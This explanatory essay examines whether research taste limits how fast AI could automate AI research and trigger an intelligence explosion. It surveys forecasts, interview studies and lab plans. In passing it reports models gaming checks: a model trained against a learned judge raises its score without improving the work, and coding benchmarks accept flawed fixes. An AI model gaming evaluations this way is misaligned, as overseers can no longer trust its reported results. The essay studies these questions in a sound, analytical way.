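# Research taste and the speed of an AI intelligence explosion

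## Research taste and the feedback loop in AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to do the research behind the next ones. Some forecasters think AI will soon exceed human researchers at every part of the job and that progress will then speed up sharply (the rapid view). Others think AI will take over the coding but progress will still be limited by research taste, which is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from results (the constraint view).

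People close to the work disagree about how far and how fast automated research would advance AI. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject for AI company researchers, policy experts, academics and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions tended to fall into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people in every domain, while the other expected slower progress and a plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. Participants also kept talking past each other because they had different ideas of how research would be automated. Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI researchers do and which parts of their work a machine can speed up.

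### One cycle of AI research

AI research is mostly experimental. Nobody can work out on paper how a large neural network will behave after a change to its training data, so researchers make the change, train a model and measure the result. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers to describe their work, and their accounts fit a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One described starting each cycle by "trying to figure out what I think the important problem is", then looking for a way to make progress on it, and only then doing the "raw execution work".

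*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgment, includes a problem small enough to follow step by step. A researcher has to choose training text for a small language model that must work in nine languages. The researcher may pick 500 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages full of spam, menus and cookie notices. Every language counts equally in the final score, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

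A research group whose models do badly in Zulu could work on the choice of training text, spend the same weeks on a new network architecture, pay for more Zulu text, or leave Zulu for later. Choosing among these options is problem selection, the part of research taste that determines which questions are worth working on. The group makes this choice before it runs any experiment, and often learns only months later whether it chose well.

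Once the problem is set, the researcher designs an experiment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the researcher starts with a baseline run that leaves the spam in and gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. The Zulu and Basque text is repeated until it fills its share, which for Zulu means going through the same pages more than four times. Nobody expects this run to score best, but without it the researcher could not tell later how much of a good score came from filtering and how much from balancing the languages. The researcher also asks for the prediction error in each language as well as the average, because the average could hide a loss in Zulu behind a gain in German. Choices like these are experimental taste, the part of research taste that applies after someone has set the problem.

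The next step is implementation, which involves writing the code that builds the selection, fixing its bugs, starting the training run, watching for crashes, and scoring the finished model. The researcher has already specified the run, and this step carries out that specification faithfully. In the example, an AI coding agent does all of this and reports the results, but it is instructed not to explain them or suggest what to try next.

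Interpreting the results also takes judgment. Suppose a later run with a spam filter lowers the average error slightly. The filter may have worked, but two training runs can also differ by chance, and the filter may have helped Mandarin while removing half of the scarce Zulu text. Experimental taste includes reading the result correctly and then deciding whether to repeat the run, adjust the filter or drop the idea. If the researcher concludes that better data selection would bring little further improvement and that the group should work on something else, the cycle returns to problem selection.

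The division between taste and implementation follows job titles fairly closely. Toner and colleagues write that at most leading AI companies, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power, while research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and find the bugs. In practice the roles overlap, and the border between taste and implementation is blurred too. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt to list what AI researchers do, the way economists list the tasks in other occupations. It includes more than sixty tasks in six categories. It divides tasks more finely where they call for some taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks.

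Judgment takes up a fairly small part of a researcher's working day. The eight researchers Owen interviewed described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and all of them stressed how much time they spent on engineering and debugging. The interviews took place in 2024, before AI agents could do much of that work, and eight people are a small sample. Still, their answers explain why so many forecasters expected automating coding to matter a great deal for AI progress.

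### From better AI to faster research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea that AI might speed up its own development. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

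Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes research taste, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at choosing problems and interpreting experiments. Good therefore doesn't treat taste as a separate question. For the machines of the day, however, Good grants "the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and leaves the advantage in imagination to man, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

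The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps produce the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and complain that people have since used it for several different things. In the central loop, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps find the next algorithmic improvement.

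A feedback loop of this kind can exist without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that a company's AI capabilities, on some agreed scale, double every twelve months, and that AI then takes over the research and does it three times faster. The next doubling takes four months. If later doublings also take four months, progress is much faster than before but is not accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the doublings keep getting shorter, say twelve months, then ten, then nine, while the company adds no staff or computing power.

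An intelligence explosion is a more extreme case, and writers differ on how extreme. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This would happen if, for example, each doubling took half as long as the one before. If the first took twelve months, the next would take six, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical system could keep that up. Forecasters more often use the term loosely, for a period in which self-sustaining acceleration packs many years of AI progress into a short time. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some economic models predict years of progress at the current rate arriving within months. Most of the argument over research taste is about this looser sense.

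Good wrote in 1965 that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research each time its capability doubles. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the last, progress continues at a constant pace. If it takes three times as much, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. They derive an exact condition for the loop to sustain itself, and automating every research task does not guarantee that the condition holds.

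Checking whether this is happening requires a measure that can still distinguish between models as they improve. A single benchmark can't do this once models score close to full marks. Many of the estimates in this debate therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, giving more credit for success on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

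### When one step sets the pace

The loop can also stall if one part of the research cycle stays slow while the rest speeds up. In a 100-day project, for example, implementation might take 70 days and judgment 30. If AI makes implementation 20 times faster but people still do the judgment at their usual speed, the 70 days shrink to 3.5 and the project takes 33.5 days, which is about three times faster. Even if implementation were instant, the project would still take 30 days, so the speed-up could never exceed about 3.3 times.

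Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If implementation takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The ceiling depends entirely on the share that nobody has sped up:

| Implementation's share of the time | Speed-up if it becomes 20 times faster | Speed-up if it becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
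| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10.0 |

In the 100-day project, judgment takes up nine-tenths of the time left after the 20-fold improvement. Judgment is now the binding constraint, the input that limits output, so adding more of the other inputs achieves little. Making the coding agents even faster could save at most another three and a half days.

The 70% is an illustration, and real figures are scarce. One researcher told Owen that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate work that takes up 60% of the researcher's time, which would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Another thought that the same ability would save hours or days in a project of several months, a barely noticeable speed-up. The share must vary a great deal from one project to the next.

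The calculation overstates AI's advantage in one respect. It includes the time spent running experiments in the 70 days and assumes AI shortens it along with the rest, but a training run occupies the chips for just as long whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Experimental compute, the computing power a company spends on research experiments rather than on training its final models or serving its users, can therefore limit the pace of research on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

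Scarce computing power makes taste more valuable. A researcher who picks the right experiment at the first attempt learns as much from one run as a colleague with worse taste learns from several, which has much the same effect as buying more chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, relies heavily on this point. It marks the full automation of coding with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. After that milestone, it predicts that further gains in coding will matter less and less because compute for experiments runs short, and that any intelligence explosion will come mainly from better taste.

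The 100-day calculation leaves out that possibility because it assumes human judgment throughout. If AI matched human judgment but worked 20 times as fast, the 30 days would become a day and a half and, ignoring limits on chips, the whole project would speed up 20-fold. AI could also speed up the project by judging better. Suppose the project consists of ten cycles of experiment and interpretation, and an AI with better taste needs only five to reach the same result. Even with judgment at human speed, 33.5 days would become fewer than 17, a sixfold speed-up on the original 100. An AI with poor taste that needed 30 cycles where a person needs ten would lose the whole gain from its faster coding.

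Both camps can accept this arithmetic. On the constraint view, the 30 days will stay close to 30 long after the other 70 are gone, because AI will not soon match good researchers at deciding what to try and what to believe. On the rapid view, the 30 days will shrink soon after the other 70 are gone, because human judgment is just another level of ability for AI to surpass.

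## The case that research taste will hold AI progress back

People who think research taste will hold AI progress back mostly agree that AI will take over implementation. They disagree about how long human judgment will limit the speed of progress after that. In the weak version of this view, AI acquires good research taste late, so an intelligence explosion comes years after coding is automated. In the strong version, AI cannot acquire good taste from anything that happens inside a data centre, so self-sustaining acceleration never starts and progress continues to depend on human researchers or on slow contact with the outside world.

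The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a weak version of this case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), arguing that taste will delay progress. He expects AI to automate engineering and then routine model research, such as tuning settings and comparing architectures. After that, he thinks, each extra batch of agents and chips will bring more repetition and less new knowledge. A researcher gets a great deal out of three or four agents and some can direct 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI systems to hit the same limit soon, because agents running on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. The final bottlenecks would then be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Lambert expects this period to last a few years.

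### Which parts of the job researchers expect to be hard

Researchers themselves tend to expect judgment to be the last part of their job that AI takes over. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full write-up of the eight interviews, sorts the work by how easily the interviewees thought AI could do it:

| Part of the work | Ease of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions, high-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
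| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Researchers disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Writing prototypes, debugging | Easier | Coding tools keep improving, and fixes are easy to check |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations and high reliability |

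All eight said that automation over the next five years would centre on implementation, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Unreliable implementation also makes results harder to interpret. One researcher told Owen about asking an agent to test a method from a paper. The agent reported failure, and the researcher would have to find out whether the method didn't work or the agent had made a mistake.

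Two interviewees doubted that a researcher could delegate the coding without losing something. One said that writing out a new experiment yourself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of doing good research. If so, taste develops partly through implementation, and a researcher who delegates all the coding may end up with worse judgment.

A later and larger interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), found similar views among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was validation, because a model can produce any number of ideas but somebody has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are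 mediocre while a few are enormously valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

These are opinions about the future, and they varied by employer. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. There are three arguments that the obstacles are real.

### Taste as a stock that wears out

Taste may come late because researchers learn it from experience. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in science and AI, treats it as a stock, like a company's machinery. Researchers and teams add to the stock by observing experiments, directly or through colleagues. It loses value as people forget and as the field moves on, since a feel for what worked on last year's models is less useful for this year's.

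Sourbut describes the model in words, but a small calculation shows one of its consequences. Suppose a team gains one unit of taste from each experiment, observes 100 experiments a month and loses 5% of its accumulated taste each month. Its taste settles at 2,000 units, where the monthly loss of 100 units equals the monthly gain. If the field then moves twice as fast and the loss rises to 10%, the team's taste settles at 1,000 units. Faster progress therefore reduces the taste that drives it, unless the team observes twice as many experiments or learns twice as much from each one.

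An AI can learn some of what researchers know from papers and web pages. Sourbut expects these sources to run out before the AI reaches the frontier, because much of the newest experience is unwritten or secret. One of Owen's interviewees similarly said that most of the daily work of dealing with problems in large computing clusters would never appear in a research paper.

An AI also can't easily make up for missing experience by thinking harder. Suppose it generates many proposals and keeps the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Generating a thousand times as many proposals therefore yields less than three times the gain, even if the AI always recognises the best one. Sourbut concedes that real reasoning does better than this, because a thinker can refine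 an earlier idea instead of starting afresh. Extra proposals would also help more if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, as Field's doctoral student believed, but only if the system can spot them.

The main reply came from a critic who accepted most of Sourbut's model but argued that copies of an AI can pool what they observe. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance the frontier one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while an AI that learns from all its copies would see all 1,000. The critic concluded that an AI could gather more relevant experience in under a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, so needing experience would be a bottleneck but would not cause long delays. Sourbut answered that people in a laboratory also learn from one another, though some of what they learn is lost along the way, and that the two of them had roughly the same model with different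 numbers.

Software has a real advantage because a company can train one model on the records of every copy, but it is conjecture that this would produce frontier taste within a year. Ten and 1,000 are illustrative figures, and experience counts only if the system turns it into better judgment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites work in which a model's behaviour improved over repeated rounds of training but no knowledge of method accumulated, a failure the researchers named "scientific amnesia". Lambert's point about similar agents also applies, since 1,000 copies that favour the same experiments make far fewer than 1,000 distinct observations. The experiments also need computing power, which may be scarce for reasons unrelated to taste.

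### Answers that are slow to check

The second argument starts from how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that succeeded. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. He argues that these gains don't show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

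It takes a lot of time and experimentation to find out whether a research direction is valuable. If a programming exercise takes a minute to attempt and mark, one copy of a model can learn from 1,440 of them in a day, but if a research direction takes six months to evaluate, the same copy can learn from only two a year. More copies can explore more directions at once, but each direction needs its own experiments, and the results still take six months.

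Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank highest. Execution feedback from tests and benchmarks comes second and can pass a faulty program. Learned judges, which are AI models trained or instructed to grade answers, come third, and a model's own confidence comes last. Across the papers they surveyed, self-improvement works best where the check is strongest, though they describe this pattern as qualitative. They also cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in the revisions fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restored progress.

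Research taste falls mostly at the weak end of the hierarchy, and part of it lies outside the hierarchy. Chen and colleagues separate judging a proposed direction from deciding which questions to consider. Judging a direction resembles verification, and researchers can now test models on it. Deciding which questions to consider includes noticing that a question is no longer worth answering even though scores on it are still rising. A system with an honest and accurate evaluator could still spend a year on the wrong question.

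In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel pressed this argument on Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel's example was scaling laws, which let companies predict how a model will improve with more data and computing power. Discovering them eventually helped companies train better models, but an AI would have had to decide to investigate the question and invent a way to analyse it long before that reward arrived. Patel thought training a model to do this would take far longer than training it to lower an error score.

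Greenblatt replied that a company can break AI research into small tasks that a computer can score. For instance, it can ask an AI to train a tiny language model on eight chips, and reward the AI for reaching a given error rate sooner. He argued that AI research suits this kind of training better than mathematics does in some respects, because partial progress is visible and separate improvements usually add up. He also regards machine learning as a shallow field, in which scaling laws take minutes to explain. He thinks AI is held back more by a lack of detailed intuition about which experiments will work than by a lack of deep insight, and that it can gain this intuition through practice.

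Greenblatt's reply rests partly on evidence. Training on checkable problems has worked very well in mathematics, and by his account skills learned there have carried over to harder problems. He predicts that practice on small research tasks will also carry over to large ones, with transfer that is "pretty good, but not amazing". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), disputes what he takes to be Patel's premise, that AI learns to do only what it has checkable examples of. He says he does not think of even current models that way.

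A company could also train a preference for good ideas directly, by collecting experts' judgments and rewarding a model for agreeing with them. As some support for this, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, though they were comparing chatbot answers, not research plans. They also cite the known problem that when a model is trained heavily to score well with a learned judge, the true quality of its output rises and then falls, because the model learns to raise its score in ways that don't improve the work. It is not known whether trained preferences would hold up under such pressure in research.

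Patel no longer holds the view he defended in August. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months, partly because of AI's progress in checkable fields. He has kept part of his old position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Salvaggio, writing a few days after *The avalanche* was published, was not persuaded. He pointed to an experiment in which agents kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

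### Predicting what will be worth learning

To learn a preference for good ideas, a system needs a target to predict. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) try to define that target mathematically in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They consider a system that sets its own problems and learns from them. It must choose a problem before working on it, so it needs an estimate of how much it would learn. Surprise is a bad estimate because television static is always unpredictable but teaches nothing.

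They treat learning as compression. A system has learned something about its data if it can now describe the data in fewer bits. Let *x* be what the system already knows, in compressed form, joined to a new object. Then K^r(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* within *r* steps of computation. For a billion digits of pi, the shortest program has to list the digits if few steps are allowed. With enough steps, a program of a few lines can calculate them, so K^r drops sharply. Each such drop is a discovery. An object is interesting if the system, having seen how K^r(*x*) changes up to some number of steps, should expect it to drop further with more steps.

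Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple models of computation were consistent with this. A machine can therefore have a rudimentary form of taste by favouring lines of work that have recently made progress and abandoning those that have stalled. This is evidence against the strong version of the constraint view. But the rule would do badly on objects whose structure emerges only after very long effort, and some of the most valuable research problems may be like that.

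A fuller sense of interestingness is hard to learn because judgments about what is interesting are hard to check. What counts as interesting keeps changing, since an object stops being instructive once the system has learned from it. Measuring how much the system would gain from one object may require a full training run. And when a model improves after training on a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement.

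One shortcut is to ask a language model what a person would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this works in practice, but they doubt that it will work everywhere, because a machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a human something new. Their proofs concern strings of bits, and it is unknown how far they apply to a research programme at an AI company.

### Contact with real problems

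The third argument is that no amount of research inside a data centre can replace practice in the world. Reed (2026) makes this argument most fully in *The Goodhart Singularity*, and credits earlier versions to Herbie Bradley, in a series of tweets, and to Patel, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI that improved itself against benchmarks in isolation would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

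Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. He cites a company that builds training exercises for AI models, where one engineer may spend a week on an exercise to correct a single observed failure. For most jobs, he says, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples, nor would simulation, because an AI that had never done a job could not tell whether its simulation was accurate. Some of the necessary information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until people act. Reed concludes that AI will acquire most skills only as fast as companies put it to work.

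Reed's best evidence comes from coding, the field with the best data. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed reasons that if a coding benchmark can be that misleading, one for running a restaurant or a government would be even more so.

Reed's argument implies a limit on the breadth of an intelligence explosion more than on its speed. He accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that it would then quickly master everything else. He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work itself and an AI company is its own customer. AI research could have the same advantage, since its experiments run on the company's own chips and return a measured result.

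Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that gives this reply some support. It ran the later stages of training for a mid-sized language model over several weeks without human intervention, proposing changes, launching runs, reading the results and deciding what to keep. It finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. It also showed experimental taste when it detected that its internal score had stopped tracking outside performance and changed its strategy. But people had chosen the goal and the range of permitted changes, so the result provides little evidence about problem selection.

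Even at an AI company, some of that choice depends on the outside world. Lambert notes a long-standing gap between models that score better and models that users find more productive. It is unknown whether a company's own use of its models would give it enough feedback to close the gap. Reed considers whether automated researchers could avoid this difficulty by inventing a learning method so good that an AI could pick up any job within moments of starting it. He argues that they would need varied real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Neither he nor his opponents have evidence on this.

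### Whether taste could prevent an explosion

Chen and colleagues build the strong version of the sceptical position from three claims. First, training a system on its own output, with no outside signal, makes it worse. Second, even with an outside signal, computing and physical limits may rule out runaway growth. Third, current systems lack the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff, namely research taste and problem selection.

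The first claim has the strongest formal support. In a *Nature* paper cited by Chen and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data and degenerate. Hector Zenil has argued mathematically that models decline whenever the share of outside signal shrinks towards zero. But an AI company has no reason to let the share shrink that far, because every experiment it runs can bring in new outside signal. Chen and colleagues also conclude that no practical system needs to run as a closed loop.

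Their third claim describes the AI systems of mid-2026. AI may gain a missing ability within a year, so the claim supports a delay of unknown length. Chen and colleagues also point out that none of the theoretical results limits what AI could achieve while people choose the direction. The strong version therefore depends on how much outside signal a self-improving system needs and whether AI research can generate it fast enough. Chen and colleagues found no study that measured the minimum needed.

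## The case that AI will soon pass human researchers

People who hold the rapid view expect AI to acquire research taste much as it acquired other abilities, and soon after it takes over coding. They see no reason for it to stop improving at the level of the best human researchers.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expect AI's research taste to keep improving after the Automated Coder arrives, until it matches the best human researcher's. The company would then have what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher, and AI could improve itself without human researchers.

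Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that fully automated AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data without needing more chips. They assume that AI already does all of the research, including the parts that require taste, so their argument is a reason to expect rapid progress after that point but not evidence that AI will reach it.

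Two of the fullest statements of the rapid view come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Its co-founder Jack Clark published *Automating AI Research* in May 2026, and Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June. Clark wrote the second essay with Marina Favaro, so the two are not independent.

### How soon, and how sure

The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different milestones. Clark's milestone is a leading model that trains its own successor without human help. A model could do that with quite ordinary taste, by repeating a known recipe on a larger scale. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a higher milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Zvi Mowshowitz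 responds to that forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

Two other forecasts cover what happens after automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how many years of progress such an explosion would compress into one. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

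| Forecaster | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model trains its own successor | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI designs and builds its own successors | No figure; "not inevitable", but possibly soon |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
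| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | More than three years of progress in under one year | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | More than ten years of progress in under one year | About 20% |

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his group, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Three months later all his co-authors expected one in 2027, largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to move their forecasts earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

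### Taste as one more capability

Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability", something AI systems fail at for a time and then become good at. It cites three earlier examples: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes and solving linguistic riddles. Kokotajlo draws the same lesson from the past decade of deep learning, in which AI systems overcame one supposed limit after another.

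He also expects taste to improve alongside coding, and guesses that AI taste will be improving noticeably by the time coding agents make programmers ten or a hundred times faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, run with his own settings, a tenfold speed-up in coding coincided with taste equal to that of the median researcher at an AI company. The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, similarly expected the first superhuman coder to arrive with some research taste.

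One of Anthropic's examples shows why the two abilities might develop together. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days people would normally have needed. Claude had to suspect a cause, choose a test that could rule it out and read the result correctly. These are the skills of experimental taste, though here the problem had a definite answer.

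Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

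The increase is more informative than the 64% figure, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was known to be poor, and even a mediocre adviser would often improve on those. A footnote reports the result for 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases. Together, the results suggest that by the spring of 2026 Claude could often improve on researchers' poor choices but seldom on their strong ones. The test also covered only single steps within an investigation that a person had chosen.

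The record of fallen limits also has a weakness, because it leaves out the abilities that AI still lacks. Kokotajlo accepts that two gaps look serious. Current systems need far more examples than people do to learn something, and they don't keep learning from experience as they work. He isn't sure that AI research requires either ability at a human level. A company could train its models on the experience of every deployed agent, update them regularly and give each one a huge set of files to consult. If that were enough to automate most of the research, the automated researchers could then work on closing the two gaps.

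### Beyond the best human researchers

If training improves taste, there is no obvious reason for an AI's taste to stop improving once it matches the best people's. The AI Futures Project therefore defines further levels. At the next one, the AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median. If the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would be nine above it. This definition makes the idea precise, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build such a system.

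There is now some direct evidence that AI can exceed the human level. On the experimental problems set by Jaffe and Sherburn, the best model outperformed the human expert baseline at roughly one-thirtieth of the average cost per run. This evidence covers only experimental taste.

AI's research taste may also improve quickly from the level of weak human researchers to that of strong ones. To estimate how quickly, the AI Futures Project looked at how long AI had taken to cover the same range of human performance on other measures. Progress in mathematics impressed Patel most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

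Even an AI with no better instincts than a good researcher could put much more thought into each experiment. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, so each experiment gets about 40 hours of human thought. AI 2027's superhuman coders would outnumber the human researchers 30 to 1, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. If AI researchers had the same advantages in planning experiments, they could do 900 times as much work with the same chips, and each experiment would get 36,000 hours of thought, or about 18 working years.

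They could spend those hours reading the records of earlier runs, trying out the idea on tiny models, looking for flaws in the design and predicting each possible result. It is harder to say how much this would improve the experiment. Sourbut's point about choosing the best of many proposals also applies to thinking, since each extra hour probably helps less than the one before. Some facts about large models can also be learned only by training one. Lifland suggests that a company with plenty of this labour could also move into kinds of research that need a lot of thought and few chips.

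### Persistence and rare insight

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works well, give it more data or computing power, fix what breaks and scale up again. They also run many variations on old experiments, and software can choose the variations. Paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Clark doubts that AI can produce such ideas yet, but he thinks it could still advance the field through persistence, though more slowly than if it were inventive.

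Patel questions how much inspiration even the transformer required. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a good way to train networks in parallel and pass information across long texts. Patel thinks current AI is especially good at this sort of discovery because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields.

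The history can also be read less encouragingly. If the parts were available for two years and a field full of capable people didn't put them together, recognising which combination mattered may have been the hard part. Rare ideas can also account for a large share of progress even if they take up little of researchers' time. Twenty improvements of 5% each make a system about 2.7 times as efficient, which is less than the gain from a single idea that triples efficiency.

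Clark's argument implies that AI can make progress with little taste, which is different from claiming that taste is one more capability AI will acquire. He treats creativity as an obstacle, and this is why he gives full automation only a 30% chance for 2027. If it hasn't come by the end of 2028, he says, this will probably have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach that people will have to fix.

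Anthropic also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste. It says setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so people could concentrate on that while Claude did the rest. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 9% would cap the speed-up at about 11 times, and a share of 1% at 100 times, before counting the wait for chips. Anthropic calls this "compounding acceleration", but the cap would stay fixed as long as people did their share at the usual speed. For research to keep getting faster, the human share would have to keep shrinking, so AI would have to take over some of the judgment.

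### The laboratories' plans

OpenAI has set the most specific dates. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two targets on a livestream in autumn 2025. The company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company reached the first target by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second target is much more ambitious, since Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher of 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI has therefore given itself 18 months to go from AI that mostly handles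 implementation to AI that can choose which problems to work on.

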